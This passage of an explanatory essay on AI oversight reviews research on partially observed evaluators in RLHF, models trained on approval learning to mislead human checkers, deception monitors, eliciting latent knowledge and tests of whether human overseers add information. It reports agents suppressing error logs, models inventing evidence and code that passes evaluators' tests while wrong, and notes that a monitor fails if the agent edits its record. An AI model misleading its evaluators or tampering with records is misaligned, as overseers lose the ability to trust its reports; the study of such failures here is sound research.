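Developers who know what their evaluators can see might correct for it. Instead of assuming that the preferred work was better, they can look for true values that would lead a person with those beliefs to make those choices. Theorem 5.2 describes how much this can recover, supposing that the developers know the evaluator's beliefs exactly and have unlimited comparisons. A candidate return function fits all the choices if and only if it equals

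G + G′ + *c*,

where *c* is a constant and G′ belongs to a set that Lang and colleagues call the ambiguity. In symbols, the ambiguity is ker B ∩ im Γ. A member of ker B averages out to zero under the evaluator's beliefs, whatever they observe. A member of im Γ is a return that comes from adding up rewards for individual states. If the only function with both properties is zero, the choices reveal everything that training needs, because a constant never changes which policy is best.

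The CUDA example is ambiguous because a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. If the evaluator considers the two cases equally likely, raising the value of one by 100 and lowering the other by 100 changes none of their choices. So even with perfect knowledge of the evaluator, their choices cannot rule out a return function that rewards the agent highly for suppressing errors. The NumPy example has no ambiguity.

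Lang and colleagues tested the correction in four settings, two for each example, with *r* = 1 and a simulated evaluator whose beliefs the training process knew. Standard training chose a suboptimal policy in all four. The corrected version chose the best policy in three, but it still suppressed errors in the CUDA setting with even odds. The theory also left an ambiguity in the other CUDA setting, and Lang and colleagues attributed the success there to luck, so the theory accounts for only two of the three successes.

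Human beliefs are hard to model because they differ from one evaluator to the next, and nobody forms a belief about every detail of a complex system. If the ambiguity is zero, small mistakes about the beliefs cause only small mistakes in the inferred returns. Otherwise, some return functions that fit the choices lead to policies even worse than those from standard training. An owner who can afford a door switch will probably find it easier to add one than to model the supervisor's beliefs.

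### Experiments with human evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether approval-based training makes errors harder for real people to catch. In one task, a model answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (pieces of words) and argued for its answer. The 35 evaluators had only three minutes to check the answer against the passage. In the other task, a model wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each one and could run it on their own tests.

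The reading model got its reward from one of two automatic judges. One judge imitated people's ratings of arguments about such passages, and the other imitated general preferences between chatbot answers. The programming model got its reward when its program passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people relied on simple tests.

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. The evaluators also became worse at judging.

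| Task and training signal | Evaluators' error rate, before → after training | Wrong outputs they accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The trained reading model invented evidence that people found more convincing, and it argued for wrong answers more consistently. The programming result is more worrying for anyone who relies on independent checks, because the students ran the code themselves. They spent slightly longer on each program after the model was trained (558 seconds against 540), yet some wrong programs passed all three to five of a student's tests, which the model had never seen. Running a test lets the overseer see independently what the program does on that input, but this helps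 little if the overseer always picks the kind of input on which training has already made the program work.

Later work has weakened the wider conclusion. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, examined the code and found that the automatic judges for the reading task never saw the passage. The model saw only a short extract, which in about 86–88% of cases lacked the information needed to answer. The model could hardly learn to be right, and the judges could not reward it for being right, so it could only learn to sound persuasive.

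Chandna and colleagues reran the training with general preferences, using the full passages, a newer model and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They then cut the passages and hid them from the judge again but kept the newer model and the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text cannot fully explain the original pattern. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators or rerun the training for the programming task, where the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

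*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from the original team. The team says that training software commonly cuts off long texts, and that a judge without the passage represents people who have no time to check a long article. The critics say they would be "somewhat surprised" if the faults they found explained most of the programming result.

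The figures are still good evidence that people can get worse at judging a model after such training, but they don't reliably indicate how often this happens when developers give the model and the judge the text they need. Even the critics accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

### Adding a monitor that sees more

If an evaluator's partial view rewards the wrong behaviour, developers can add a second judge that sees more. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) train an AI monitor alongside the agent. The monitor reads the full record of the agent's actions and their effects and writes a critique of any deception it finds. A separate AI verifier checks the critique against the record. If the verifier confirms the critique, the monitor gains reward and the agent loses it.

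Li and colleagues restate the earlier theorem to show how large the penalty must be. A policy's evaluation error is J_obs(π) − J(π). A worse policy can look best only if its evaluation error exceeds the best policy's by at least the difference in their true returns. In the CUDA table, hiding errors has an evaluation error of 1.5 and loses 0.5 in true return, while honest logging has no evaluation error. An average penalty above 1.5 would be enough to make hiding errors score worse than honest logging. The result still holds if the verifier makes some mistakes, as long as they are too small to make a false critique score better than a true one and the penalty stays large enough.

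In tests on small language models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, the method beat the strongest alternative by 26.0% at reducing deception in role-play. It also led to 15.3% more tasks completed without deception in answering questions with a search tool, and 39.8% more in online shopping. The gains persisted when the monitor was notably weaker than the agent. These results are encouraging for work that leaves a full record, as much software work can. But the monitor cannot expose a false claim about something missing from the record, and it loses its independent access if the agent can edit the record.

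### Getting the model to tell what it knows

When only the AI has the missing fact, the natural remedy is to ask it. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu called the difficulty with this the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it knows about facts its overseer cannot observe. Lang and colleagues note that solving it would bring training closer to the case where the evaluator sees everything, but in 2024 they still considered it unsolved.

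Developers could train the model to answer questions truthfully, but people can grade only the answers they can check. Suppose developers ask the installing agent whether CUDA failed. When the log shows an error, the truthful answer is also the one the evaluator expects, so it gets a good grade. When the log doesn't show what happened, the two answers may differ, but the evaluator cannot tell which one the agent gave. An agent that has learned to report what people would believe can therefore get the same grades as one that has learned to report what it knows. Lang and colleagues also warn that a model may represent the world in concepts that do not translate neatly into human ones.

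Another approach is to examine the model's internal activity instead of its answers. Wen and colleagues tried this with a probe, a small classifier that checks that activity for signs of falsehood. Earlier researchers had used a similar probe to detect flawed programs from a model they had deliberately trained to write them, and it scored 99.3%, where guessing scores 50%. Wen and colleagues' probe did little better than guessing on the model that had learned from approval. It may have missed information inside the model that the programs were wrong, or the model may not have contained that information.

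### An AI that knows and a human who does not look

An AI can know the decisive fact and share its overseer's interests, yet still fail to prevent harm. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, imagines a warehouse robot that proposes to fetch an item from a high shelf at speed. The robot detects with its cameras and force sensors that a shelf bracket has partly collapsed and that the stack will probably fall. The operator on the floor cannot see this, and the robot does not know how much the operator cares about safety compared with speed.

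For an operator who cares about both, the fast grasp is worth +430 on average if the rack is sound and −840 if it is not. Before this round, the operator believes that there is a 30% chance of a hazard. Going ahead therefore appears to be worth

0.70 × 430 − 0.30 × 840 = +49,

and the operator would let it happen. Only a belief in a hazard above 430/1,270, or about 34%, would lead to a shutdown.

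The robot can either act or ask for oversight, which costs 100. If it acts, the operator cannot stop it. If the operator treats a request as routine and sticks to the 30%, asking changes nothing, so the robot saves the 100 and acts without asking. The stack falls even though both the robot and the operator would have preferred to stop. Tong calls the range of cases where this happens a "slab" of avoidable harm.

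The remedy in the model is to give the request a clear meaning. If both sides understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, a request raises the operator's belief that there is a hazard from 30% to certainty, and the operator stops the grasp. A request would lose this meaning if the interface asked for confirmation of everything.

Over repeated rounds the operator may learn anyway, but it can take an accident. With a damaged rack, 90% of grasps end in a fallen stack or a dropped item. This never happens with an undamaged rack, so the first such accident shows the operator that the rack is damaged. Alternatively, the robot can keep asking whenever there is a hazard. An operator who ignores the first request but learns what it meant will respond to the next one.

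Tong assumes that the robot and the operator have the same goal, which may not be true of an AI trained on approval. If people give a robot lower ratings for interrupting them, training could teach it to ask less often, even when it has found a broken bracket.

The operator in the model also has no way to inspect the rack. With the same figures, a check that always revealed the bracket's condition would raise the operator's expected return from 49 to 0.70 × 430 = 301. The check would therefore be worth up to 252 to the operator, and it would work even if the robot never asked.

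## Testing whether the overseer adds information

Tong's warehouse example supplies every probability, so anyone can calculate what a check of the rack is worth. In real work, someone has to find out from records whether the overseer contributes anything. Comparing the overseer's accuracy with the AI's only shows which should decide if one of them has to decide alone. Even if the AI is right more often, the overseer may still know something that the AI does not.

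Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, show this with a small example. An outcome Y depends on two things and some random noise:

Y = X + U + noise.

The AI sees X but not U. The human sees both, so U is the human's private information. The AI makes the best prediction anyone could make from X alone, which is X itself. The human uses the evidence crudely, noticing only whether X and U are positive or negative:

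human's prediction = sign(X) + sign(U) + the human's own noise.

Alur and colleagues simulated this with X spread evenly between −2 and 2, U spread evenly between −1 and 1, and a standard deviation of 1 for each kind of noise. The AI's average squared error was 1.33 and the human's was 2.67. Even the best rescaling of the human's predictions only reduced their error to 1.92. But combining X with the human's prediction could reduce the error to about 1.2, because the prediction contains a little information about U.

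Now suppose that the human ignores U and predicts sign(X) plus noise. This human is also less accurate than the AI, but has no useful information to add. An accuracy comparison favors the AI in both cases, so it cannot show whether the human adds information.

### Swapping judgements between matching cases

Alur and colleagues start from the hypothesis that the human adds nothing. In symbols, with Ŷ for the human's judgement, this null hypothesis is

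Y ⊥ Ŷ | X.

In words, once you know the AI's inputs, the human's judgement tells you nothing more about the outcome. The test needs past cases with the AI's inputs, the human's judgement and the true outcome, and it goes like this:

1. Pair up cases whose inputs are the same, or as close as possible.
2. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the two human judgements and leave the inputs and outcomes where they are.
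3. Add up the loss, for example the number of wrong judgements, in this partly swapped set of cases.
4. Repeat the coin tosses many times, and count how often the swapped set has a lower loss than the real one. If this almost never happens, reject the null hypothesis.

Suppose two patients have identical inputs, and the doctor knows nothing else about them. Which patient got which judgement is then a matter of luck, so swapping the judgements should improve accuracy as often as it reduces it. If swapping nearly always reduces accuracy across many such pairs, the doctor must have told the patients apart by something outside the inputs.

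The test detects whether the human has access to information that the AI lacks. A human who only weighs the same inputs more wisely than the AI will not pass, because they will reach the same judgement about two patients whose inputs are identical. The test can also use pairs that match on the AI's prediction instead of its inputs. Passing that version shows that the human adds something to this particular AI, but that could be either new information or better reasoning.

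In the simulated example, with 1,000 cases and 100 pairs, the test detected the hidden U in 94% of runs. When the pairs also matched on U, so that the human had no private information, the test gave a false positive in 3% of runs.

Poor matches can cause false positives. Alur and colleagues ran another simulation with 500 cases, each with three inputs, and a human who had no private information. When they paired every case, however poor the match, the test gave a false positive every time. The cases in a poor pair have different inputs, so a human who only uses those inputs can appear to have private information.

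### Bleeding patients in the emergency room

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three American hospitals with gastrointestinal bleeding between 2014 and 2018. Physicians decided whether to admit each patient or send them home. They can consult the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which runs from 0 to 23 and uses nine inputs: two blood tests, blood pressure, pulse, sex, and whether the patient has heart failure, has liver disease, has black stools, or fainted with the bleed. Guidelines suggest that patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home.

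The study counted an admission as correct if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and came back with bleeding within 30 days. About 42% of the patients had at least one of these adverse outcomes.

| Who decides | Patients admitted | Accuracy | Patients with an adverse outcome who were admitted | Other patients sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
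| Physicians | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The rule that admits patients who score above 7 is much more accurate than the physicians. But it would have sent home roughly 400 patients who went on to have an adverse outcome, while the physicians sent home about 15. Accuracy counts a missed bleed and an unnecessary night in hospital as equally bad, which no physician does. The rule that admits patients who score above 1 is a fairer comparison. It would admit fewer patients than the physicians did and miss only slightly more adverse outcomes.

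For the test, Alur and colleagues formed 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine inputs. Swapping the physicians' decisions within a pair changes the number of mistakes only if they admitted one patient and discharged the other, and only one of the two had an adverse outcome. That was true of 44 pairs. The swap increased the number of mistakes in 42 of them and reduced it in 2.

If the physicians had known nothing beyond the nine inputs, each of the 44 pairs would have had an even chance of favoring them, and the chance of at least 42 doing so would be below one in ten billion. The result does not depend on how much worse a missed bleed is than a needless admission, because each harmful swap adds one missed bleed and one needless admission. So the physicians, who were 55% accurate, had information that no algorithm could extract from those nine inputs.

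Alur and colleagues don't know what that information was. They suggest blood thinners as one possibility, since these drugs make severe bleeding more likely and are not among the nine inputs. The hospital may have no record of them for a patient who has had little contact with it, but a physician can ask the patient.

The physicians' advantage might come simply from seeing finer readings. The score sorts blood tests, pulse and blood pressure into bands, whereas a physician sees the actual numbers, so two patients in the same bands may look different to the physician. Alur and colleagues therefore ran the test again on the measured values, pairing patients as closely as they could. The swaps went 36 to 6 in the physicians' favour. No pair matched exactly, but finer readings seem unlikely to account for most of the advantage.

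The way the study recorded outcomes may make the physicians' decisions look better than they were. A patient in hospital may get an urgent procedure that they would have managed without at home, and the admission then looks correct. A gastrointestinal specialist usually decided on the procedure, not the emergency physician, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The study also couldn't track patients who returned to a hospital outside the system, so it probably counted some mistaken discharges as correct. And if one of the three hospitals had sicker patients and also admitted people more readily, that alone would make the physicians' decisions look better.

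The main limitation is that the score has only nine inputs. An input for blood thinners would be easy to add, and a model that reads the whole record may already take them into account. The study shows that these physicians added information to this score, but an AI with more inputs would need a new test. The test also does not show that the physicians added a lot of information. Swapping their decisions made no difference in 956 of the 1,000 pairs.

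### Opportunity and risk of override

To find out how much an overseer could improve the results, it helps to count two kinds of case separately:

- the opportunity is the share of cases in which the human is right and the AI is wrong;
- the risk of override is the share of cases in which the human is wrong and the AI is right.

The human's accuracy minus the AI's is the opportunity minus the risk, as in Grove and Meehl's comparison of right and wrong overrulings.

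Take 1,000 invented cases in which the AI makes 100 errors. One overseer has independent access and the other sees only the AI report.

| | Independent access | AI report only |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors corrected | 60 | 10 |
| Correct AI outputs spoiled | 18 | 9 |
| Errors left | 58 | 99 |
| Overrulings that were right | 77% | 53% |

The overseer with only the report spoils half as many correct outputs as the other overseer, and more than half of their overrulings are right. But they remove only one error in 1,000 cases. A manager who judged overseers by how rarely they spoil correct outputs would choose the wrong one.

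Even the better overseer, who corrects 60% of the AI's errors and spoils 2% of its correct outputs, can add more errors than they correct. If the AI improves until it makes only 20 errors in 1,000 cases and the overseer's rates stay the same, they will correct 12 errors and add about 20. This overseer breaks even when the AI makes about 32 errors per 1,000 cases. The overseer with only the report breaks even at about 91, so a slight improvement in the AI would make them add more errors than they correct. An overseer of a very good AI must therefore spoil very few correct outputs, which usually means overruling the AI only on strong evidence.

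A large opportunity doesn't prove that an overseer adds information, either. Suppose the questions are all yes or no, and somebody answers them by tossing a coin. The coin will be right in about 50 of the AI's 100 errors, an opportunity of 5%, close to the 6% of the overseer with independent access. It will also be wrong in about 450 of the cases the AI gets right. The coin would fail the swap test, since its answers have nothing to do with the outcome.

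### Two studies of people and language models

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (October 2026), Shi, Christ and colleagues measured opportunity and risk on 3,957 safety-relevant items from eight datasets. "Complementarity" here means that people and AI together do better than either alone. The tasks included judging whether an AI assistant was deceiving someone, whether a household robot should refuse an instruction, and which answers to a question about a culture were true. The researchers collected 35,613 judgements from 416 paid online raters and used the most common answer among three raters as the human answer.

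The human answers were right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 65.3% of the time. Only the human was right in 12.7% of cases (the opportunity), and only Sonnet was right in 15.5% (the risk of override). For Google's Gemini 3 Flash, the corresponding figures were 13.2% and 14.2%. A hypothetical oracle that picked the right answer whenever either the human or the model had it would have been right 78.0% of the time with Sonnet and 76.6% with Gemini.

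The oracle is an upper bound that nobody can reach in practice, because choosing the right answer every time would require knowing it already. When only one of Sonnet and the human committee was right, the committee was right 45% of the time, so letting the committee overrule Sonnet at every disagreement would have made the results worse. The researchers also chose tasks on which a screening model scored below 70%, to leave room for improvement. They rejected a test of spotting hidden backdoors in code because the model already got 95.8% right, which limits the opportunity to 4.2 percentage points however good the human is.

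The human answers were still more useful than Gemini's for correcting Sonnet's errors. On a scale where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones, the correlation between human and model errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between the two models. People corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets, although they were slightly less accurate than Gemini overall. People are a better check on a model than a second model is if they are about as accurate as the second model and share fewer of the first model's errors. Low correlation alone is not enough, because random guesses would also have errors unrelated to the model's.

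Shi and colleagues did not capture this benefit on average by choosing between the human answer and the AI's. They tried several rules for choosing, across 260 combinations of task, model, form of assistance and measure of confidence. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results, the average outcome was 0.3 percentage points below the better of the two sources.

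They also looked at people who had help from an AI. In one form of assistance, raters saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short argument. On the items that Sonnet got wrong when it worked alone, human accuracy was 20.6% with this help and 36.7% without it. On the items that Sonnet got right, human accuracy was 7.3 points higher with help. Overall accuracy hardly differed, at 61.7% with help and 62.5% without. But the opportunity was only about 7% with help and 12.7% without, so the assisted raters were a much weaker check on Sonnet's errors. In a second form of assistance, Gemini divided the task into smaller questions and filled in most of the answers. The difference was similar, at 21.8% with help and 36.2% without.

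Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons are not causal. They collected the assisted and unassisted answers in separate studies and have no record of assigning raters at random, so differences between the raters may explain some of the gap. The Sonnet that wrote the suggestions also had no web search, while the Sonnet used for comparison could search on the factual tasks, so some raters may have followed suggestions based on less information.

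Their account of two mistakes they caught is useful to anyone planning such a test. On one dataset, leftover ratings from an earlier round had increased the unassisted groups to about seven people per question, compared with three in the assisted groups. Larger groups vote more accurately, so this made assistance look worse than it was. On another dataset, assistance looked better than it was because the software that read the answers had silently discarded 25.8% of the unassisted responses for their format, but almost none of the responses from people who worked through Gemini's smaller questions.

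*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, May 2026), a smaller study, found less to gain. It compared 420 online raters with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on questions about knowledge, long texts, reasoning and deception. The opportunity was 8.9%. On the 952 test items, the model was right 68.9% of the time and people 49.9%, which implies a risk of override of roughly 28%, three times the opportunity. The best rule for combining them reached 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 percentage points, or about four items. The study was far too small to rule out chance as the explanation.

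The combining rules relied on confidence, but on the deception tasks the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. Nobody could therefore use its confidence to decide which cases to hand to a person.

The May study also gives a reason not to generalise from the fall in corrections that Shi and colleagues saw. On 122 items where the model was unsure, Xu and colleagues showed people its two likeliest answers. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model had been right and by 5.3 points where it had been wrong, though the smaller rise could be chance. Both studies suggest that such help does more for people when the AI is right than when it is wrong, but only Shi and colleagues saw corrections fall.

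### Different access or different judgement

Someone setting up oversight needs to know whether an overseer's opportunity to contribute comes from access to different facts or from different judgement, because a better model may remove an advantage in judgement without gaining any new source of facts. Neither study was designed to separate the two, but some details help.

The clearest signs that people and the model had access to different information are in questions that people could look up. Xu and colleagues allowed their raters to use the web and even other AI tools, as long as they did not rely on AI alone. In one set of research questions, all 12 that people got right and the model got wrong were simple enough to answer with a direct search, such as naming the oldest film produced by Catherine Deneuve. People may have answered these correctly by looking them up. However, the paper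 is unclear about whether the model could also search when it answered alone. If it could, the difference might be in how well they searched.

In the October study, the human committees got 80.4% of a similar set of questions right. Qwen 3.5 9B, a small model that apparently had no search tool, got 7.9% right, which left an opportunity of about 74%. With the same committees and questions, Gemini, which had web search, got 89.2% right, and the opportunity was about 4%. Gemini is also a stronger model in other ways, so search may not explain the whole difference, but the comparison shows that an opportunity figure means little without a description of the AI and its inputs.

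Most of the other disagreements look like differences in judgement, because the people and the AI read the same text. In one of the May study's deception tasks, people noticed an assistant steering a conversation towards getting a researcher's email address, while the model flagged suspicious links presented as educational resources. Both clues were in the transcript. People presumably recognised the manipulation from their experience of other people, which is general knowledge rather than an observation of the case.

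Some of the human advantage may just reflect a lower threshold for refusing tasks. In one group of household tasks in the October study, people correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, and the reverse happened twice. But people also wrongly refused 15 safe tasks that Sonnet accepted, and the reverse happened once. People were more cautious, and a developer could perhaps get much of the same benefit by telling Sonnet to be more cautious.

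Nearly all the questions about culture (1,141 of 1,227) had exactly one true answer, although the format allowed several. Among the questions that only one side got right, people were right on 96 and Sonnet on 23 when Sonnet had marked more than one answer as true. When Sonnet had marked exactly one, it was right on 133 and people on 20. Sonnet would probably get many of those 96 questions right if it were told to expect a single true answer, so people's advantage on them is a poor reason to keep a human overseer.

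Nobody in either study could make direct observations, such as by examining a patient or walking over to a door, so we can learn little from these figures about overseers who can. The raters were also mostly laypeople, and experts might have done better on specialised questions. A cleaner design would have the same people judge the same kind of case with and without the extra evidence, as researchers have done with radiologists and clinical history.

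### A protocol for testing an overseer

None of the studies described here tests a whole oversight process, but their methods and mistakes suggest how to test one. The cold store is again the example.

**Overseers can record their judgement before they see the AI's output.** The night supervisor reads the battery thermometer, looks at the door and writes down whether the store is safe, how sure they are and what they relied on. The supervisor sees the AI's report only after this, and then makes the final decision. Shi and colleagues propose asking for a judgement first to preserve human corrections, though they did not test it. It also helps with measurement, because nobody can tell what the supervisor would have thought on their own once they have read the AI's "all normal".

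Supervisors' first judgements, made before they see the AI's report, show where they could correct the AI and where they might wrongly override it. Their final decisions show whether they did. Suppose supervisors identify 60 of the AI's 100 errors on their own, but their final decisions correct only 25. They had the evidence but abandoned at least 35 correct judgements, so a better sensor would not solve the problem. If supervisors cannot record any judgement until the AI's report appears, they have no independent access to the evidence.

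An evaluator can measure how much a channel contributes by hiding it on randomly chosen nights. If the supervisor does equally well without the thermometer, for example, either the thermometer adds nothing or the supervisor isn't using it. The number of people judging each case and the form of their answers should stay the same throughout, for the reasons Shi and colleagues discovered.

**The outcomes should come from a separate source**, not from the AI's log or the supervisor's own opinion the next morning. The owner could use a sealed temperature recorder inside a pallet, read by someone who doesn't know what the AI or the supervisor said. The recorder should be there every night or on a random sample of nights. Checking only the nights when the AI and the supervisor disagreed would be enough to calculate opportunity and risk for a yes-or-no question, but it would miss every shared-source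 error, because the two agree on the nights when those errors occur.

The outcome used to judge a decision should also not depend on that decision. If the supervisor calls a technician, who repairs the cooling before the fish warms up, the morning's temperature will make the call look needless. The temperature at the moment of the decision is a better standard. Such a standard is often harder to find in hospitals, as the bleeding patients show.

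With enough past cases, the owner can then run the swap test. It suits an AI with a few inputs, like the Glasgow-Blatchford score. An AI that reads long records or images will rarely receive two identical cases, so the owner can instead pair cases on the AI's output and confidence. Another option is to train one model to predict the outcome from the AI's inputs and a second from the same inputs plus the human's judgement, then check whether the second predicts new cases better. Alur and colleagues mention this two-model comparison as an alternative to their test.

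Either way, the test needs many cases. In one of their simulations, 150 informative pairs gave an 80% chance of detecting a human who was right in about 60% of them. With 25 pairs, the human had to be right in about 75% for the same chance of detection. Only 44 of the 1,000 emergency-room pairs were informative, and at that rate, getting 150 would take about 3,400 pairs.

**Insert known errors.** If the AI is wrong once in 100 nights, a year of records will contain three or four errors, which is too few to measure how many the supervisor catches. The owner can add more by replaying old nights or by staging some with no fish at stake. Two kinds are worth inserting:

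- The AI report is wrong but the independent evidence is right. The screen says "Door: closed" while the door stands open. A supervisor with independent access should catch this.
- A shared source is wrong. The wall probe sticks at −20 °C, and both the AI and the office display show it. A supervisor who relies on the display will miss this, and one who reads the battery thermometer can catch it.

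The results give the share of errors that the supervisor catches. Multiplying that share by how often the AI makes such errors in normal work gives an estimate of the opportunity. If supervisors catch 60% of inserted errors and the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, the opportunity is about 6%. With fifty inserted errors, a 60% catch rate would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The replay must also include plenty of nights when the AI was right, so that it can measure the risk of override. Staged errors may be easier to spot than real ones, and people who expect them will probably look harder than usual, so it is safer to treat the catch rate as an upper limit.

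**The test needs repeating whenever the AI or its inputs change.** If the owner connects the battery thermometer to the AI, the AI will probably make fewer errors, and the supervisor will no longer have any temperature reading that the AI lacks. The old result came from an arrangement in which only the supervisor had that reading. A new model also needs a new test, even if its inputs stay the same, because it may make better use of them. The overseer who removed 42 errors from an AI that made 100 would, with the same behaviour, add about 8 to one that made 20.

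## Bringing the overseer's own observation into the decision

An overseer can have the decisive fact and still decide against their own evidence after reading the AI's report. In Shi and colleagues' study, raters who saw Sonnet's suggestions corrected fewer of its errors than raters who worked alone. But hiding the AI's report is rarely a good solution, because it often contains information the overseer needs.

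### What the AI's report adds

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, work out what an AI's report is worth to somebody who already has evidence. They define the value *v* of a piece of information as the most it could reduce a person's expected loss if the person used it perfectly. If H is what the human knows and A is the AI's report, the value of the report to that human is

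v(A | H) = v(A, H) − v(H),

which is the value of having both minus the value of what the human had already. Tests of an AI on its own measure something closer to v(A), the report's value to a person who knows nothing else.

The two values can differ greatly. Suppose a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If one of them flags a patient and the other's finding is unknown, the chance of disease is 6.5%, which may be too low to justify treatment. If both flag the patient on separate evidence, it is 83.1%. Each finding is therefore nearly useless alone but valuable when combined with the other. Conversely, an AI that reads the same X-ray as an expert may give an accurate report that adds almost nothing to the expert's.

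Amin and colleagues describe this with an overlap coefficient, λ, the share of the AI's evidence that the overseer already has. If the AI relies on 30 equally good cues and the overseer knows 20 of them, λ is two thirds. For a given quality of human and AI evidence, more overlap makes the AI's report less valuable, because less of it is new. A better model that draws on the same kinds of source will have roughly the same overlap as the old one, but adding a new sensor can change it.

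A perfect reasoner never loses by seeing the report, since they can always ignore it and decide as before. But perfect reasoning requires knowing how reliable both sides are and how much evidence they share, and hardly anyone knows that. For squared error and some other common measures of loss, Amin and colleagues show that

gain from seeing the report = v(A | H) − cost of misusing it.

The report does harm when the second term is larger than the first.

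### Counting the same evidence twice

An overseer can misuse a report by treating it as independent when it rests on evidence they have already counted. Suppose the cold store's supervisor thinks there is a 20% chance that the door has jammed open, or odds of 1 to 4. The office display, connected directly to the wall probe, then shows the air warming. If warming is six times as likely with the door open as with it shut, the supervisor should multiply the odds by six, giving 6 to 4, or 60%.

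The AI reads the same probe and reports that the door may be open. This report adds no new evidence, so the probability is still 60%. A supervisor who treats it as fresh evidence will multiply the odds by six again and get 36 to 4, or 90%. That would be correct if the AI had relied on separate, equally strong evidence, such as footage from a camera pointed at the door.

The same mistake can cancel a good observation. Suppose the screen shows "Door: closed", which is only a copy of the AI's command. That message would appear whether or not the door had jammed, so the supervisor should stay at 60%. If they take it for a sensor reading and divide the odds by six, they are back at 20%, as if they had never seen the air warming.

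Amin and colleagues calculate when double counting outweighs the benefit of the AI's new evidence. They measure the strength of evidence by its precision, the inverse of the variance of its errors. Let τ₀ be the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, τ_H that of the human's evidence and τ_A that of the AI's. If λ is below one half, even a person who double counts gains from the report. If λ is above one half, they gain only when

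τ_A > (τ₀ + τ_H)(2λ − 1).

With τ₀ and τ_H both equal to 1 and an overlap of two thirds, the AI's report reduces the person's average squared error only if the AI's precision exceeds 0.67. At a precision of 0.5, the report increases that error from 0.500 to 0.507, while a perfect reasoner would use it to reduce the error to 0.483. Above a precision of about 1.11, the AI alone does better than the person with its help. If more than 75% of the AI's evidence overlaps, this person and the AI together never do better than the better of the two alone.

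Amin and colleagues conclude that automation eventually becomes the better choice if AI keeps improving and people keep making this mistake. The second condition matters because, in their model, a person who combined the evidence correctly would always add something. Nobody has yet measured the overlap in real workplaces, so the thresholds are useful mainly as a warning that a weak AI can make a competent overseer worse.

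### Giving the AI the same weight every time

In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong suggest that people tend to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, and use the same weights whether or not they have valuable private information. They call this naïve advice weighting.

On the night the door jams, the battery thermometer reads −14 °C and the AI's display reads −19.2 °C. A supervisor who always averages the two gets −16.6 °C, which is below the limit of −15 °C, and leaves the store running. On an ordinary night, the window is fogged and the supervisor can only guess −17 °C. The AI correctly displays −20 °C, so the average is off by 1.5 degrees. The supervisor should have given the AI less weight on the first night and more on the second. Changing the constant weight would improve the answer on one night but worsen it on the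 other.

### Child-protection workers and judges

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county began showing them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from official records. A technical fault then made some scores wrong, partly because the software returned zeros for facts that were in the records. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) analyzed 11,802 referrals, using the fault to study how screeners treat a mistaken score.

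When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, the screeners sent almost 60% of families for investigation if the score was too low, and around 30% otherwise. The outcomes suggest that this was sensible, because investigators opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low, and for 15% of the others in that band. The screeners were worse at resisting scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale, where investigation was "mandatory" unless a supervisor agreed to drop it. They sent 66% of all the families with this label for investigation, and 57% of those who had it by mistake.

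De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that the screeners could still hear the call and look up the original records, which were right even when the score was wrong. The screeners had also learned the job before there was a score, and people hired later may lack practice working without one.

The study doesn't show that anyone noticed the errors. A family whose score was too low had a worse history than the score implied, so a screener who read the records and gave every score the same weight would have investigated more of these families without noticing an error. The screeners did use the score, since their decisions followed the county's model more closely after the model was introduced, but they also kept using their other evidence.

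Bail judges seem to do much worse. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied a large mid-Atlantic US city where an algorithm recommends releasing or detaining each defendant before trial, and a judge decides. They counted a released defendant as committing misconduct if the defendant missed court or was arrested for a new crime. Lenient judges see more misconduct because they release more people, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, so they estimated it from the results of more lenient judges. They could do this because the court assigned cases almost at random.

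The judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, an increase of 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen at random. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm.

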